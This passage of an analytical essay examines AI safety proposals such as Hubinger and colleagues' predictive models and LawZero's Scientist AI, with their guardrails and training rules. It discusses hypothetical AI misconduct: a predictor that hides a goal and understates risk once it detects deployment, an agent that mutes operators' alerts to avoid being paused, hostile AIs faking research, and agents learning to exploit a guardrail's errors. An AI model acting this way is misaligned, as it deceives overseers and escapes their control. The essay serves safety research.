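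Pretraining uses text that is fixed in advance, so a model's predictions cannot change it. Hubinger and colleagues note that such training never rewards a model for considering the effects of its predictions, but never rewards it for ignoring them either. LawZero proposes to remedy this with consequence-invariant training, in which those effects never count for or against the system.

### An honest answer can still be a dangerous plan

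Even if an oracle never tries to influence its readers, a plan it writes for them may be dangerous. Yudkowsky had this case in mind when he argued that a strong enough plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out. A plan to achieve something very hard has to overcome whatever stands in the way, which often includes other people. The search for such a plan doesn't favour plans that also protect everything people care about but forgot to mention.

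Suppose that one plan in a billion would achieve the requested result, and that only one in a hundred of those would avoid a disaster the request didn't rule out. An oracle that returned a successful plan at random would give its users a disastrous one 99% of the time without lying. Those figures are invented, but the argument depends heavily on the real proportion of successful plans that would cause a disaster, which nobody knows for any important task.

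Ngo's reply about chess shows that strong search isn't enough to make a plan dangerous. Anyone can safely play the moves a chess program recommends, because the rules specify everything that can follow from each one. A drug-design program may also consider only molecules and score them only on how well they bind to their target, but patients then take the resulting drug, which could damage their livers in ways the score doesn't measure. Laboratory tests and trials exist to catch what the score leaves out. Founding a company involves dealing with people from the start, and no score can cover everything they might do in response.

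Ngo's reply therefore works well for oracles in closed domains, where they may already be superhuman. It offers much less protection when an oracle makes open-ended plans for the real world, as some critical tasks may require. Nobody has yet identified an output that people could check and that would be enough for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if people ask follow-up questions before carrying out a plan. An honest oracle could tell them what else the plan would do, who it might harm, and whether they would approve of the result. Suppose three follow-up questions each exposed 90% of the disastrous plans that the earlier ones missed. In the example above, the share of disastrous plans among those that remained would fall from 99% to about 9%, which is still far too high if a mistake would be irreversible. People would also have to think of the right questions, including ones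 about dangers they have never encountered.

An oracle also can't write out every long plan in full. A research project with 30 experiments, each with two possible results, could unfold in more than a billion ways. The oracle could recommend one experiment at a time, which would let people reconsider after each result. It could instead give them a program that chooses the experiments, but then they would have to trust the program.

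### Asking what future researchers would write

Follow-up questions help only if the answers are about the facts. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor that is trained on camera footage and guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows it still in place, the footage looks as if nothing had happened. The system may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but its predictions are about the footage. Hubinger and colleagues looked for safe uses of a system that only predicts what people would observe, rather than relying on extracting that information.

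Hubinger and colleagues' main proposal is to have a language model predict useful human work. The user gives it the opening of a document, and the model continues with text that is likely to follow. If the opening shows that the document is an AI safety paper from several years in the future, a good enough predictor might write something close to the paper that researchers would eventually produce. It could do this without having goals of its own, although it would have to model researchers who have them. They think hidden goals are less likely to arise from training a model to predict than from the alternatives they know of, because prediction is a simple training goal.

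A predictive model produces the most likely text, which may be much worse than the best it could write. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote what it called a full solution, although the text gave little more than an outline. They also suspected that GPT-3.5 treated documents supposedly from the future as present-day fiction. Labelling all the training text with its date and source might help, and so might training on text in chronological order.

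A more serious risk is that the model will predict an AI's writing instead of a human's. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to guessing who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the best guess was a brilliant human, but by 2022 the player was almost certainly a computer. Similarly, the better the research someone asks for, the more likely the model is to attribute it to an AI. If the model attributes it to a hostile AI, it may write research designed to mislead the reader.

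Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to people publishing a full solution to alignment within a year. It also assigns a probability of one in 10,000 that a hostile superhuman AI already exists and will publish a convincing fake. If a user tells the model that a solution has appeared, a fake is ten times as likely as a real solution, so the model will write a fake about 91% of the time. If the user instead asks for a modest advance that people have a one in ten chance of making, the risk of a fake falls to about 0.1%.

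This is why Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for less. They think careful requests might produce work as good as the best that people could do, but not work beyond what any conceivable human society could produce. Users also can't safely build up to a major advance by feeding each predicted paper back in as if it were real, because a year of research that appears overnight is more suspicious than research that took a year, and so each round makes a hostile author more likely. Users can run many modest requests in parallel, although each one may carry its own small risk.

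A model of ordinary ability could only make its best guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it. Hubinger and colleagues compare using that guess to taking advice from a human researcher who is trying hard to act as such an AI would.

One option is to have the model predict text from a world where AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. This makes a future hostile AI less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists and is faking the evidence. Another option is to remove all AI-written text from the training data so that the model predicts what people would write. That has become harder because developers now often train models on other models' solutions. After OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, a good predictor would also assign a significant probability to an AI having written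 any remarkable new proof, though an AI author need not be hostile.

### Checking answers that people could not have found

Researchers can test some of these worries now. They could repeat the bank example with large language models and see whether the models publish the accurate forecast or the one that scores best. They could also ask a model for increasingly ambitious research and measure the quality of each answer and the probability the model assigns to an AI having written it. Hubinger and colleagues recommend not making the requests more ambitious once the answers stop improving, since that would add risk without benefit.

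People's ability to check the answers matters most. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work by hand, but multiplying 83 by 97 quickly confirms that they are right. A method for detecting concealed aims in a neural network is harder to check, because it could pass every test people think of and still fail on the system they most need to catch. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that machine-checkable proofs will solve this, because people don't know how to state most of what they want from a powerful AI in a form that a machine can verify.

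Researchers could measure how well people check answers by using problems that specialists have solved but the participants can't. Each participant would get either a sound answer or one with a serious flaw that an AI had tried to hide, and would have plenty of time and the chance to ask follow-up questions. If participants accepted 80% of the sound answers and 10% of the flawed ones, and saw equal numbers of each, about 11% of the answers they accepted would be flawed. That error rate might be low enough for choosing which experiment to try next, but not for deciding whether to release a powerful AI.

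A test of whether people can check an oracle's answers would have to use flaws that an AI had found by trying many versions on similar participants. An oracle rewarded in training for convincing people would find the same weaknesses, so a test with ordinary mistakes would overstate how well people can check its answers. The researchers would then need to repeat the test with harder problems until participants could no longer tell good answers from bad. Beyond that point, making the oracle more capable would not give its users answers they had good reason to trust.

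## Can Scientist AI understand the world without wanting anything from it?

Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles may already have goals, and the designs reward them for honesty. LawZero wants to train a system that never acquires goals. The system would give the probability that a statement is true, and nothing in its training would depend on what people did after reading the answer. Researchers could use it for the plan's critical tasks, which are testing hypotheses and judging whether the actions of other AI systems are safe.

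Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In the summary LawZero publishes, they warn that the leading companies are building general-purpose agents that people could misuse or lose control of. Their alternative combines a model that generates theories to explain data with a second component that uses those theories to answer questions.

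*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) explains the aim by dividing agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, so LawZero would pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

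Fornasiere and colleagues rely largely on analogies to argue that intelligence can grow without goals, which is the point in dispute. The laws of physics predict where an apple will fall without favouring any landing place, and a simulator based on those laws wouldn't favour one either. But the simulator only applies known laws. Scientist AI would also have to find explanations that nobody has given it, which is harder to imagine without some kind of search.

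### Recording who said what

Four months later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the outline into a formal design. Ordinary text mixes facts with mistakes, lies and sales talk, and a language model learns to continue all of them. The design's first step, called contextualization, therefore rewrites the training data so that every record is true. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record states that this website made that claim in that year. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems are still stated as facts. Everything else is recorded as a "communication act", with its source and date.

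The truth of each claim is then a hidden variable that the system has to estimate. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a reviewer would call it effective 90% of the time if it worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. One favourable review raises the chance that it works to 75%, and three independent ones raise it to about 96%. If the second and third reviews were copied from the first, the chance stays at 75%. If the manufacturer would call the drug effective 90% of the time whether or not it worked, a favourable review from the manufacturer leaves the chance at 50%.

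Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with text claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim. A system trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make the claim, without necessarily treating it as true.

Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what contextualization must achieve but given no algorithm for it, and LawZero lists no implementation among its research. Contextualizing a large part of the internet would require an automated system that can distinguish a measurement from someone's report of one. If that system made the same mistake consistently, falsehoods would enter the training data as facts.

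### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that y is true given x and all the records in the data. To calculate this exactly, one would start with a prior that gives every possible causal model of the world some probability and favours simpler ones, then shift probability towards the models that best explain the records. There are too many models for this, so the network learns an approximation.

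Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of computation. An honest Predictor can still be wrong when the data are poor. If nothing in the data reveals a hazard, it will miss the hazard, and the safety argument doesn't cover that case.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might bear on a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over the possibilities. With one hidden fact z,

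Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) · Q(y | x, not z).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the liver turns a new drug into a toxic compound. If the probability of liver damage is 60% when this happens and 5% when it doesn't, the overall probability of damage is 16%. When a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate what is true even on subjects where the data contain only what people have said.

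Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code around the Predictor, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, uses it as a guardrail. The code asks how likely some specified harm is if the system gives the answer (p₁) and if it gives none (p₀). The system withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds,

Δ = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

reaches a threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, and gives a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, a figure added here for illustration, the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The system returns no prediction.

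Answers that each pass this check can still add up to a large risk. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore need to assume separately that the guardrail of an ideal Predictor would keep the risk of a whole deployment acceptable. They leave this assumption to be justified for a concrete design.

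### What the training rule forbids

Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that the Predictor never gains by influencing the events it predicts, as the forecaster in the bank example did by announcing a run. The training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep must not reward, penalise or rank a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers.

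The Predictor's training and selection exclude reinforcement learning on what happens after an answer, training on whether users liked it, and keeping the version whose forecasts did best after release. The Predictor may still learn about consequences. For example, it can train on the question of whether publishing a certain forecast would start a bank run, provided that its score depends on how closely its answer matches the posterior and not on whether a run would be welcome. If LawZero later observes the effects of an answer, it can add them as ordinary records to the data for another training run.

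Ordinary pretraining on fixed text already seems to satisfy most of this rule, so much of the novelty is in following it after pretraining. That could be hard for a company, because developers usually improve a product by watching how it performs with customers, and Bengio and colleagues don't want deployment results to influence the choice of future Predictors.

The rule also has a mathematical form. Exchanging possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged, turns each Predictor into a counterpart. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its counterpart the same way. In one example, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast affects the chance of each move. A Predictor that steered the counter towards +5 would push it right from both −3 and +3. But the mirror image of a push right at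 −3 is a push left at +3, so no consequence-invariant Predictor can steer that way. It could steer the counter towards zero, because that pattern is its own mirror image.

The protection depends on how many futures have a counterpart that is equally likely and alike in every other respect, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. A future in which people switch an AI off has no obvious counterpart of this kind. Bengio and colleagues also say that the exact relationship between the plain rule and the mathematical one needs further work.

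### A bound with two unknown numbers

Even if developers follow the rule, the network that comes out of training could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers have set. They prove that

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

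R_shell and C_bad are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors in a band.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose three bands contain 1, 2 and 5 dangerous Predictors per billion before training. R_shell is then the largest of these shares, 5 in a billion. If training can multiply a band's dangerous share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most 5 in a million, whichever band training ends in. If training could multiply it by 200 million, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

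The short proof multiplies the dangerous share of each band by C_bad and averages over the bands where training might end. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They give reasons to expect C_bad and R_shell to be small but don't prove it. They say neither can be computed directly in practice, and LawZero lists no measurement of either.

Their case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be one in 10^20,000. They point out that the theorem does not assume independence, and in a real network one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a Predictor that had learned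 that flattery is harmless would misjudge every flattering reply. If one in 100 Predictors in some band had learned that, and it was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least one in 100.

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. A simpler result depends on neither number, so it holds even if this argument fails. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and it is then safe if the ideal guardrail is adequate. This result doesn't cover a Predictor that is still some way from the posterior.

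LawZero tells general readers that "SAI training does not produce a schemer", but the theorem supports only the weaker claim that such training would rarely produce one if two unmeasured numbers are small. This is a reason to have other protections. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system, in which partly independent controls would supplement the Predictor's estimates of risk.

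### Could a goal arise inside the network anyway?

An inner optimiser is a process that forms inside a network during training and searches for ways to achieve its own objective. The networks that learned to plan in Sokoban, and perhaps in rhyming verse, show that training can produce planning nobody built in when planning improves the score. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither a random network nor the ideal scientist it is trained to become has coherent goals, and that training is unlikely to produce a lasting goal in between because such a goal requires many coordinated choices. This is a good argument against a goal arising by chance, but it doesn't rule out one that arises because it helps the network predict.

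Suppose a network had a goal, predicted accurately throughout training so that training would not change it, and then understated a risk when something important depended on the answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior gives a correct answer to every question, including those people ask after release, so the understatement is an error that the training loss penalises. They also require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training.

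The penalty could be tiny, though. Suppose 1% of training questions concern safety, and for one in a thousand of those the Predictor gives a probability of 1% when the posterior probability is 30%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, these errors add about 0.000008 to the average loss, which random variation in training could easily hide.

Such a network would also have to tell training from use. In the one experiment that LawZero describes on its research page, researchers blanked out some of a language model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, or added random noise to that activity, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the blanking method, called dropout, during training, so a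 network might be able to recognise training without any clue in the text.

The experiment tested ordinary language models, so it shows only that the ability is common, not that a Predictor would use it. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder, though it could still respond to a clue within a single question.

### Are dangerous Predictors easy for training to reach?

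Bengio and colleagues use a geometric argument to support their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. They treat each Predictor in a band as differing from the posterior in some direction, in a space with roughly one dimension per question. If the space had a million dimensions, 1,000 of which mattered for a particular harm, and all directions were equally likely, then on average 0.1% of a Predictor's squared deviation would fall in those 1,000 dimensions. If a Predictor were dangerous only when that share reached 1%, their formula would put the fraction of dangerous Predictors below one in 10^3,000.

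Some changes to a network hardly affect its loss, so training can drift much further in those directions than in others. If harmful errors lay along them, and typically made up 1% of the deviation instead of 0.1%, the estimate would give no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses to test whether any information available to the training process, such as the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, training could be favouring the dangerous ones without anyone intending it.

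R_shell is also hardest to estimate at very low loss, which is what LawZero is aiming for. Random networks practically never predict well, so nobody could collect a sample of them with very low loss. Researchers could measure how common dangerous Predictors are among those with high loss, but they would need another argument to extend the result to those with low loss.

### Knowledge the Predictor cannot put into words

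In the diamond and camera example, Hubinger and colleagues' system predicted only what the footage would show. A user of Scientist AI could ask directly whether the diamond is still in the vault. The answer helps only if those words have the same meaning in the network as they do for the user. The network might instead have learned to estimate what a careful observer would conclude. That estimate would nearly always match the truth, but it would be wrong if a thief were skilled enough to fool careful observers.

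Bengio and colleagues answer that a network can represent its data more compactly by learning a fact once than by learning separately what each source says. If a compound is toxic, for example, that one fact explains laboratory measurements, doctors' reports and warning labels in many languages. Giving the words some other meaning would make it harder to fit all this evidence together.

This argument is convincing for toxic compounds, because measurements connect what people write about them to their actual effects. It is weaker for questions where most of the evidence is what people say, because a shared mistake could also explain what they say. Whether an AI is concealing its aims is one of these questions, since most of the records about it would be people's guesses.

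The Explainer gives some further protection by stating reasons in plain language, which people can read and the Predictor can check for consistency. Knowledge that the network can't express in words would remain hidden. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved this problem, but they argue that hidden knowledge could do serious harm only through coordinated errors in the Predictor's answers, which the bound already covers. That argument is only as strong as the case that C_bad and R_shell are small.

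### Forecasts that account for their own influence

A system that ignored its own influence would make worse forecasts in cases like the bank run. To avoid such errors, the Predictor would treat its possible answers as actions and estimate the chance of a run if the system published 0%, 10% and so on. The Scaffold would then look for a figure that stays correct once people have read it.

The bank has three such figures, 10%, 60% and 90%, so the Scaffold needs a rule for choosing between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the least committal forecast, presumably 60% here. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to prefer the safest, 10%. Their rule is better for the bank, but it selects an answer because of the outcome that answer would lead to. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people write the rule and can inspect it, whereas nobody can read a preference directly from the Predictor's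 parameters.

Both rules depend on accurate predictions of what would have followed from answers the Predictor never gave, but real-world records contain only published answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these cases accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

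### Does finding good theories require directed search?

A defender of the necessity claim could grant that judging hypotheses needs no goals but reply that the hard part of science is thinking of the right hypothesis. LawZero concedes much of this. Its Explainer learns to look for useful hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues call this component the generator and don't hold it to the same safety standard as the Predictor. They allow it to produce even misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral Predictor evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

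An Explainer might mislead by raising only the considerations that favour one side. This would fail with a perfectly consistent Predictor, which would average over whether each proposed fact was true. In the liver example, its answer would be 16% whichever hidden fact the Explainer proposed. But actual networks are inconsistent, and the Explainer is useful because its proposals can improve the Predictor's answer. If developers rewarded the Explainer for finding arguments that the Predictor accepts, it could learn to exploit the Predictor's inconsistencies rather than improve its answers.

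The Explainer searches more like a theorem prover than a company founder, since it succeeds by explaining records that are already fixed. Rewarding it for proofs that a checker accepts seems compatible with consequence-invariance, because the reward doesn't depend on what anyone does with the proofs. If so, Scientist AI could keep some of the benefits of training on outcomes in mathematics and programming, but it would have to give up rewards for effects on people and markets.

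Experiments also require choices. If two theories fit all the data equally well, Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. People would have to decide what to test, but the Predictor could help by estimating how likely a result is under each theory. An experiment is informative if a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, but it can't distinguish between them if the chance is 50% under both. Ordinary code could use these estimates to rank a list of experiments, although something would first have to think of the experiments. Bengio and colleagues assign such work to people and to code outside the Predictor, and leave the safety of agents built from these parts to later research.

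### What LawZero has, and what it would have to show

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). This should pay for substantial experiments, but LawZero does not yet list any accuracy results for a Predictor of any size.

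Computing matters to LawZero because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which would take the least computing, though they say experiments with one could provide evidence about the approach. They argue that contextualization discards no information, and that one could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from a good enough Predictor. This is a reason to think the method could match language models, but doing so in practice may take as much computing as training a leading model from scratch.

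LawZero could test this by training a Predictor and an ordinary model on the same text with the same computing budget, and giving the ordinary model the usual outcome-based training. It could then compare their accuracy on events that happened after the text ends and on mathematical statements that a computer can check. If the Predictor did worse, repeating the comparison with models of several sizes would show whether the gap shrinks as the models grow.

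A different test could show whether the Predictor had learned to tell truth from opinion. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but most ulcers turned out to be caused by bacteria. A Predictor trained only on earlier records should be confident that doctors would blame stress and acid, and noticeably less confident that they were right. If it gave both statements the same probability, its factual answers would be little more informative than a poll of doctors.

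Evidence that the Predictor has no hidden ends would be harder to get. Bengio and colleagues propose training Predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would support it only weakly. If 300 independent runs produced no dangerous Predictor, and the search would have caught any that existed, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a dangerous Predictor, which might be possible with tiny networks but not with frontier ones.

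Researchers could learn more from each run by giving the Predictor a chance to steer events. They could let its forecasts influence a simulated economy and check whether its answers drifted towards whatever made the economy easier to predict. They could also plant a bias in some Predictors, such as a tendency to understate one company's risks, and check whether people who read the Explainer's reasons could find it. If larger Predictors steered more often, or if their planted biases were harder to find, the system might become dangerous before it was good enough to guard against other AIs.

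## Does a predictor without goals stay safe inside a system that acts?

LawZero's Predictor only estimates how likely statements are to be true, but a short program could turn its estimates into actions. Given a goal, the program lists some possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and carries out the likeliest one. It then gives the Predictor the result and repeats the process. In the formula for consequentialist choice, the Predictor supplies the probability of each outcome, and the program supplies the scores and picks the action with the highest total.

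In 2025, the published summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warned that bad actors might convert Scientist AI into an agent in this way. By April 2026, Yoshua Bengio had presented a version of the same construction as the next step in LawZero's research, in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents.

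Bengio would have the Predictor estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose a firm wants a customer to pay an overdue invoice, and the Predictor estimates that a polite reminder has a 40% chance of working, a phone call 55%, and a forged court letter 80%. A program that simply chooses the action most likely to get payment sends the forged letter. If it uses the probability that the customer will pay without anyone being deceived or harmed, the letter's probability drops almost to zero and the program makes the call. The Predictor's estimates are honest in both cases, including its estimate of how well a lie would work, but the agent behaves honestly only if someone includes honesty in the question put to the Predictor.

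Bengio expects such an agent to have the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor. The agent's chance of achieving a goal that is both harmful and challenging would be exponentially small, where "challenging" means beyond what a randomly initialised network could do. But the safety argument he and his colleagues published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor and leaves agents built on it to future work.

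That future work must resolve an apparent conflict. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a single network would both propose actions and check them for harm. But consequence-invariant training rules out rewarding the Predictor for the predicted effects of its outputs, and training a network to propose actions because they are expected to work seems to do this.

The agent might avoid the conflict by treating the choice of action as a prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a view from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution, so that choosing an action and updating a belief become similar calculations. In the invoice example, the program could estimate which action a firm probably took, given that the customer paid. If firms send reminders 70% of the time, call 29.9% of the time and forge letters 0.1% of the time, the probabilities are 63% for the reminder, 37% for the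 call and 0.2% for the forgery. A program that drew its action from those probabilities would rarely forge anything, even without a safety goal. It would also usually choose the reminder, although the call works better.

### Is a chess classifier already a chess player?

In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, the commenter Raymond D objected to its sharp line between agents and non-agents. Someone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. Always playing the highest-graded move then turns the classifier into a chess player, although only the label on its output has changed. A language model can likewise be described as "merely" predicting tokens, so that description is little evidence of whether it is safe.

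The writer of the reply, giving a personal view and not Bengio's, said that the risk of producing a dangerous agent depends on how a model is trained. In this view, the risk grows as the training signal depends more on outcomes, as those outcomes lie further in the future, and as more of the world lies between the model and the result. A system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it were competent. Reinforcement learning on current language models carries much less risk, and training that scores only the output itself carries the least.

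Someone in the discussion argued that acting on a model's advice makes the model an agent. The reply was that this depends on how the model was trained, not how it is used. A useful test from the same exchange is whether the model's outputs change when people plan to respond to them differently. A powerful agent's outputs have to change, because it selects them to cause some outcome even if people try to prevent it. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, so they stay the same however people plan to use them, except when a forecast affects what it forecasts.

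The Predictor passes the part of this test that applies to the oracle, but the program that uses it may not pass the rest. Suppose the program has to finish a data transfer by Friday, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will pause the job. The Predictor estimates an 85% chance of success if the program simply continues and 94% if it first mutes the operators' alerts. Both estimates are honest, and the program mutes the alerts because that gives the higher chance of success. Avoiding interruption has become an instrumental goal of the whole system, although no single part has that goal. In Fornasiere and colleagues' terms, the program has restored the affordances and goal-directedness that LawZero left out of the Predictor.

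Raymond D is therefore right that the system can have a goal, and the reply is also right that the Predictor inside it can have none. The Predictor's lack of goals still matters, because developers can remove the system's goal by deleting the program, whereas any goals that training had given the model would remain. Raymond D also worried that people can build such a program by accident whenever a model's outputs regularly cause things to happen. In that case, developers might find it hard to avoid creating an agent.

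Another participant raised a drawback that neither side had considered. If agency is useful, a training method that produces little of it may need more computing to reach a given level of ability, and the extra computing might bring some agency back. The participant thought that finding the net effect might require experiments.

### Putting the agency where people can read it

LawZero proposes keeping all the agency in code that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues let this code search databases, run simulations and call other software on three conditions. A tool must reduce the error in the Predictor's answer to the current question, its results may enter only as information, and its use must not train the Predictor to steer the world. Newly imported documents first go through contextualization, which records a website's claims as claims rather than facts. If a learned component chooses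 which tools to call, its success should be measured by better predictions, not by its effects on the world. *AI Safety* adds that the code would compare an action's likely benefits, harms and uncertainty with thresholds fixed in advance.

A goal written in code is easier to audit than one buried in billions of parameters. If a program is written to maximise payments, an auditor can see that and object. But an auditor who reads "choose the plan most likely to succeed" still doesn't know which plan the program will choose, and the code of the program that muted the alerts might not mention alerts at all.

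The guardrail has a similar limit because it checks for a harmful event that the designers have described in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues remark that a description able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can accept an imperfect description because, in their design, it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. But an agent that searches for effective plans applies that pressure, and a plan that causes a harm the designers forgot to describe passes the check even if every prediction is correct.

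### The best of 100,000 plans

Prediction errors add to the danger. Suppose a program considers 100,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful, and its safety check misses one harmful plan in 1,000. About one harmful plan then passes, along with 99,000 harmless ones. If the program picked at random from these, it would choose a harmful one about once in 99,000 tries.

But the program picks the plan that scores best on the goal, and harmful plans often score well because, like the forged letter, they break limits that other plans stay within. With a check that catches 99.9% of harmful plans, the program would still carry out a harmful plan 63% of the time if any harmful plan that passed always outscored the harmless ones. If each harmful plan that passed had only an even chance of scoring highest, the figure would be 39%.

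LawZero's bound gives little protection here, because it is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. In a search over plans, a single error is enough if it concerns a plan that does serious damage once it starts. Bengio and colleagues also argue that overconfident answers become rare among the questions people ask in deployment. But a search favours plans that look better than they are, so a question about the winning plan is not typical of those questions.

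Checking each step separately would help, since the check might then have to fail ten times to let through a harmful plan with ten steps. If each failure were independent and had a one in 1,000 chance, that would practically never happen. But a single mistaken belief, such as that a certain solvent is harmless, could make the check approve every step that uses the solvent.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained agent could make the problem worse by learning from the guardrail's past decisions which kinds of plan the guardrail wrongly accepts. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. This is a problem for his short-term proposal to put the Predictor around other companies' existing agents. Those companies could reduce the risk by keeping the guardrail's decisions out of the agents' training.

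For LawZero's own agent, he would train the proposing and checking parts together, so that the agent never optimises hard where the check is unreliable. This removes the opponent that learns to exploit the guardrail, but the two parts may then share mistakes. If the network wrongly treats the solvent as harmless, it would both overrate the plan and underrate its danger.

### What caution costs

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. Suppose that, as before, one plan in 100,000 is harmful but gets past the check, and that one in 10,000 is good enough for the task.

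| Plans considered | Chance that a harmful plan gets through | Chance that at least one plan is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Considering more plans raises both the chance of finding a good one and the chance of letting a harmful one through, and how the two compare depends on how hard the task is. If only one plan in 100,000 were good enough, the program would have to consider 100,000 plans for a 63% chance of finding one, and it would also have a 63% chance of letting a harmful plan through. A safety strategy with a very hard critical task therefore needs either a much better check or a better source of candidates. People could supply the candidates, but they would probably propose fewer original plans as well as fewer disastrous ones.

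Designers could instead widen the guardrail's safety margin. Suppose a stricter check missed only one harmful plan in 20,000 but also blocked 80% of harmless plans. With 100,000 candidates, the chance of a harmful plan getting through would fall from 63% to about 5%. If the check treated good plans like other harmless ones, about two of the ten would survive, which is an acceptable loss. But a plan that solves a very hard problem is probably unusual, and a cautious check is most likely to block unusual plans. If it blocked 98% of good plans, the chance that any of the ten would survive would be only 18%.

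Bengio also proposes that the system estimate how far it can trust each answer and reject a plan when it is unsure. This also tends to block unusual plans, and it fails when the system is wrong but confident. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example when a program is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server. LawZero's guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would need some other conservative default where inaction carries risk.

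LawZero could measure these effects in a simulated company or laboratory, where researchers know which plans are harmful. They would increase the number of candidate plans and record how often the program chose a harmful one and how often it completed the task. If the harm rose faster than in the table, the search would probably be finding the guardrail's systematic errors. The researchers could then test whether abstention or joint training reduced the harm while keeping most of the successes.

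### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Two components that are each safe alone can also become dangerous when connected. For example, one program might be able to read patients' records but not send anything, while another can send emails but not access the records. Together, they can leak the records.

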